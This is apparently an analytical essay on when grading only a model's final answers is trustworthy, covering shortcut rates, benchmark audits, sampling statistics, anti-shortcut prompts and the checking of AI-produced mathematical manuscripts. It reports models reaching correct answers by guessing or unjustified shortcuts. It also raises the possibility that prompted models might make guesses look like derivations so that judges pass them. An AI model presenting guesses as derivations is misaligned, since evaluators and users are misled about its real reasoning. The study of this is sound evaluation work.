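Reading solutions is slow and readers make mistakes, so it helps to know when a correct final answer is enough. This depends on why the answers are being graded. People grade answers to find out how often a model is correct, to rank models, to claim that a model can reason in some field, and occasionally to decide whether to accept a new mathematical result.

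### Getting true answers and ranking models

An engineer who needs to know the load at which a column buckles may not care how the model found it. If so, accuracy is the right thing to measure. But a model that reaches correct answers without valid solutions on a test may do so less often on the engineer's own problems. Suppose a model solves half the problems validly (v = 0.5) and, on a published test, gets the right answer to 30% of the rest (g = 0.3), partly because it has seen some of the answers. Its accuracy is 65%. On new problems g might be only 0.05, and its accuracy would fall to 52.5%. Final-answer grading is enough here if the test problems resemble the engineer's and their answers are no easier to guess, find or remember. Even then, the score doesn't show which answers are wrong, so any important answer still needs its own check.

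If two models reach the correct answer by luck in the same fraction of their invalid solutions, accuracy still ranks them correctly. Luck narrows the gap between their scores, but this doesn't matter when only the order is needed.

The order of models can change when their lucky rates differ, as it did at the top of the table in the audit by Ren and colleagues. Flagged answers in that audit contributed between 3.6 points (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 10.9 points (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) of a model's accuracy. On problems like these, shortcuts could therefore account for all of a lead of up to about 7 points, but almost certainly not all of a 20-point lead.

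### Conditions for a claim about reasoning

Someone who claims that a model can reason in a field needs most of its correct answers to come from valid solutions. Final-answer grading can support that claim under four conditions:

- A blind guess is very unlikely to hit the answer.
- No cheap shortcut reaches the answer, or the answer is self-certifying, like the six primes.
- The solver writes valid solutions to a large share of such problems.
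- The reference answers are correct.

A high valid share v can partly make up for a higher lucky rate g. If the grader marks every valid solution correct, at least 95% of correct answers come from valid solutions when g is no more than v / (19(1 − v)). This limit is 0.21 for a solver with v = 0.8, 0.053 with v = 0.5, and 0.006 with v = 0.1. But nobody knows v without reading some solutions, either to these problems or to similar ones.

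A routine calculation easily meets the conditions, so reading the solution would add almost nothing to checking the answer. The coefficient of x⁷ in (2 + 3x)¹² is 792 × 2⁵ × 3⁷, or 55,427,328. Nobody will guess that number, and the quick ways of getting it, such as having a program multiply out the brackets, are valid methods. Current models rarely get such problems wrong, and a second program can confirm the reference answer.

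In a classic olympiad problem, you have to find the largest number of integers that can be chosen from 1 to 100 so that none of them divides another. It's easy to guess 50, half of them, and to see that the numbers from 51 to 100 work. But that example proves only that 50 is possible. To rule out 51, we can write each number as a power of 2 times an odd number. There are only 50 odd numbers below 100, so among any 51 of the integers, two have the same odd part, and the smaller divides the larger.

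Suppose 80% of attempts without this argument still give the answer 50. A correct answer then raises the probability of a valid solution from 0.2 to 0.24 for a weak solver, and from 0.9 to 0.92 for a strong one. The strong solver's proof is probably valid, but the correct answer adds little evidence for that.

It would be better to ask for the smallest number that a set of 50 such integers can contain. The set has to use every odd part exactly once. The members with odd parts 1, 3, 9, 27 and 81 must have strictly decreasing powers of 2, or one would divide another. The member with odd part 1 is therefore at least 2⁴, and the other members are always larger. A set containing 16 can be built, so the answer is 16. A solver who knows only the example from 51 to 100 has no reason to say 16, though a computer search could still find it.

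Yes/no research questions are the worst case for grading only the answer. If asked whether Pólya's conjecture about prime factors is true, a solver who tosses a coin will be right half the time, and one who extrapolates from small cases will be wrong. Few solvers could have settled the question validly, and when Pólya posed it nobody had a reference answer. Asking for an n at which the conjecture fails would fix the question, because anyone with a computer can check 906,150,257. But this fix works only because the conjecture is false, since no single number could show that it was true.

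### Follow-up questions that a program can mark

*IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) combines proofs and final answers in one test. The 2026 version has 77 questions written by research mathematicians, who class 23 of them as open. A model can run code and search the web. It first submits a proof, which the question's author grades from 0 to 3 without knowing which model wrote it. The model then answers follow-up questions that have definite answers, and a program marks its responses.

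On the 45 questions with both kinds of grading, the correlation between the follow-up scores and the proof grades was 0.51. If both were pass or fail, and half of the attempts passed each, that correlation would mean the two verdicts agreed about three times in four. Schmitt and colleagues reasonably call final answers a useful proxy for ability, but that is too much disagreement to ignore when judging a single solution.

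Some of the disagreement may come from the proof grades. When several people graded the same proofs, two of them gave the same grade only 56% of the time. They were within one point of each other 90% of the time, but that is fairly easy on a four-point scale. Some of the additional graders marked a proof down because they didn't know that a result it cited existed.

GPT-5.4 did best on both measures, with 75% on the follow-up questions and complete solutions to 49% of the proof questions. These figures may not cover the same questions, so subtracting them doesn't show that 26% of its answers were lucky. The 75% is for the 45 questions with both kinds of grading. The 49% comes from the overall results on the proof questions, and Schmitt and colleagues don't say that these are limited to the 45. The choice of questions clearly matters, because GPT-5.4 scored 84% on the full set of follow-ups.

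The two figures also measure different things. The follow-up score is a share of points, which authors can weight by difficulty, while the 49% counts only proofs with full marks. A follow-up usually covers a special case, which a model can often solve validly without proving the general claim. To estimate the lucky rate, the researchers would have to report how often a model answered every follow-up correctly but got the proof wrong in the same attempt.

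One of their examples shows how to choose good follow-ups. The main question asks for a formula for N_g, the number of graphs of a certain kind with exactly three edges, where g is a whole number called the genus. The follow-ups ask for N₃, N₈ and N₁₀₀₀₀, which are 9, 114 and 111,198,615,276.

Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly calculated N₂ = 2, N₃ = 9 and N₄ = 21, then claimed without justification that N_g was a quadratic polynomial. It got credit for N₃. The quadratic through these three values gives 119 for N₈, which is close but wrong, and about 250 million for N₁₀₀₀₀, which is more than 400 times too small. The true formula is cubic, with terms that depend on the remainder when g is divided by 6.

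N₃ is therefore a poor test of whether a model has found the formula, and N₁₀₀₀₀ is a much better one. But a model can get N₁₀₀₀₀ right without a proof. GPT-5 worked out from theory what form the formula had to take, then calculated values and fitted the formula to them. A model that guessed the form could fit the same values and get the same answer. A model can also get N₁₀₀₀₀ right without the closed formula the question asked for. Grok 4 found an expression that was still a sum of about g terms, and a computer can add 10,000 terms instantly.

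The instructions for question authors also allow follow-ups such as whether a statement is true for n = 5. A model can guess the right answer to those half the time, so a correct answer is much weaker evidence of a valid proof than a correct value of N₁₀₀₀₀.

### Reading a sample of the correct answers

When it is unclear whether the conditions hold, a quick way to check is to read a random sample of the solutions with correct answers. Suppose a model answers 200 out of 500 problems correctly, and an expert reads 50 of those 200 solutions and finds 6 invalid. The estimated false-positive rate is 12%, so the model would have valid solutions to an estimated 0.88 × 40%, or about 35%, of the problems.

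The audit also gives an estimate of g. It implies about 24 false positives among the 200 correct answers. Adding the 300 wrong answers gives 324 attempts without a valid solution, so g is about 24/324, or 0.07.

Fifty solutions don't give a very precise estimate. The 95% interval for the false-positive rate is about 6% to 24%, which puts valid accuracy on these problems between about 30% and 38%. That is enough to show that the 40% score is somewhat inflated, but not to separate two models with similar scores. Halving the interval usually takes four times as many solutions, which in this example means reading all 200.

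Even if the expert finds no invalid solutions, the false-positive rate may be above zero. If the rate were 5%, a sample of 60 would contain no invalid solutions about 4.6% of the time (0.95⁶⁰). Finding none in 60 therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the rate is at most about 5%. In general, this upper limit is about 3 divided by the sample size, so lowering it to 1% takes a sample of 300 with no invalid solutions.

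The sample should be random, and each model needs its own, because models differ so much in how often they reach a correct answer by luck. If the claim is about hard problems, the sample should come from hard problems.

These calculations assume that the reader makes no mistakes. Let q be the share of solutions the reader flags, and let m and f again be the miss rate and the false-alarm rate. The corrected false-positive rate is

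(q − f) / (1 − m − f)

If a reader flags 12% of the solutions, missing 20% of the invalid ones and wrongly flagging 5% of the valid ones, then about 9% of the solutions are actually invalid. If the reader misses 20% but wrongly flags none, 15% are invalid. If the reader flags none of 60 solutions, a 20% miss rate raises the upper limit on the invalid share from 5% to about 6%.

The correction doesn't work with a much less reliable judge. The panel in Ren and colleagues' audit, for example, had a false-alarm rate of 17%. A judge with that rate would flag, on average, 17% of a set of entirely valid solutions, so if it flags 12%, the formula gives a negative number. Such a judge can't measure a rate this low by itself.

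A better approach is to have the model judge read everything and an expert read samples of both the flagged and the unflagged solutions. Ren and colleagues used such samples to correct their earlier judge's rate for physics from 13% to about 22%. Experts had confirmed 54% of the physics flags they checked and found shortcuts in 17% of the solutions the judge had passed, which gives

0.54 × 13% + 0.17 × 87% ≈ 22%

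About two thirds of the estimated shortcuts are in solutions that the judge had passed, so an expert who reviewed only the flagged solutions would have missed them and lowered the estimate to 7%.

### Telling the model not to take shortcuts

Changing the instructions can also make correct answers more trustworthy. Ren and colleagues ran GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on contest problems and problems from Humanity's Last Exam, first with an ordinary prompt and then with four prompts that discouraged shortcuts. One listed the forbidden shortcuts, one required the model to show that its answer was necessary or unique, and one explained the grading rule but allowed legitimate enumeration. The strictest required the model to state its planned derivation before solving and to label each key step as derived or guessed. All four let the model reply that it couldn't solve the problem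 rigorously.

The table gives the results for 1,008 attempts per prompt. The last column is calculated from the two accuracy columns.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Accuracy without shortcuts | Abstained | Flagged share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 41.5% | 34.7% | 0% | 16% |
| List of forbidden shortcuts | 38.3% | 34.8% | 13.2% | 9% |
| Answer must be necessary or unique | 37.6% | 34.1% | 16.5% | 9% |
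| Grading rule explained | 39.8% | 35.1% | 13.1% | 12% |
| Plan stated first | 33.3% | 31.3% | 22.5% | 6% |

With the milder prompts, accuracy fell by 2 to 4 points, but accuracy without shortcuts hardly changed. Ren and colleagues argue that if the models could have derived the answers they reached by shortcuts, forbidding shortcuts should have produced more solutions without them. Instead, the models mostly abstained, which supports their view that much of the lost accuracy had come from shortcuts.

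Losses were larger with the strictest prompt. Accuracy fell by 8.2 points, of which 4.8 came from flagged answers and 3.4 from answers that the judges would have accepted. A model can't be certain that its own argument is complete, so if it has to withhold doubtful solutions, it will withhold some good ones too. The loss was greatest in physics, where accuracy without shortcuts fell from 26.7% to 20.9%. The ordinary prompt had produced few correct physics answers by shortcut, so most of the correct answers lost under the strictest prompt were valid solutions.

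Most of the drop in accuracy without shortcuts came from Claude Opus 4.7, which fell from 41.2% to 33.0%. GPT-5.2 fell only from 19.6% to 18.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 43.2% to 42.6%. A ranking based on the strict prompt would therefore partly measure how cautious each model is.

Gains and losses may also cancel out in the averages. On contest mathematics, which was easier for the models, requiring the answer to be necessary or unique raised accuracy without shortcuts from 51.9% to 56.2%. Some models had evidently been taking shortcuts on problems they could solve properly.

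The measured fall in shortcuts could be larger than the real one. Ren and colleagues based the prompts and the judges' instructions on the same expert labels, so a model given these prompts might make a guess look more like a derivation, and the judges might pass it. Experts would need to read solutions written under the new prompts to find out how often this happens.

A mild prompt that allows abstention seems worth using in any test that grades only answers. It makes a correct answer better evidence of a valid solution, and few honest solutions are lost. The strictest prompt is harder to recommend except as a diagnostic, because its scores underestimate what some models can do.

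### Accepting a new result

An open problem has no reference answer to grade against, so someone has to check the argument unless the result is an object that can be verified directly. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) discusses ten research problems that the company gave to an internal model. It contrasts such work with short-answer mathematics and notes that correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

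OpenAI then made this problem much larger on 6 October 2026, when its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a broad range of new results by an unreleased model. The collection contains 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). This was a change from OpenAI's smaller release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, for which its staff helped formalise the proofs and took responsibility for their correctness.

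The day after the large release, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and two others relied on a construction that the error also invalidated. The company revised 14 more to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

Three manuscripts out of 722, or 0.4%, is not a reliable estimate of the error rate, because hardly anyone could have read much of the collection in a day. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae reports that he is mainly worried about the proofs without Lean verification.

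The number of failed attempts matters too. The model had tried roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Suppose it had validly solved 300 of them, and a screening process let through all 300 valid solutions and 2% of the other 3,700. Then 74 of the 374 released results, or about one in five, would be invalid. The real figures could be much better or worse, but a reader can't estimate them from the released results alone.

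Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems that the model failed to solve. Epoch AI offers its list of open problems partly as a "denominator" of this kind. The list doesn't depend on which problems a model has solved, so it can be used to measure how often models succeed. Both would help readers judge how sceptical to be of a particular proof before they check it, though neither would show whether the proof is correct.

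When a result has a Lean proof, someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the claim, and the written argument may not be the one Lean verified. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion, together with a Lean proof. *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, in Hindustan Times, reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code accurately reflects a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, mathematicians could accept the result based on the Lean proof, but they would still have to check the paper's argument before building on it.
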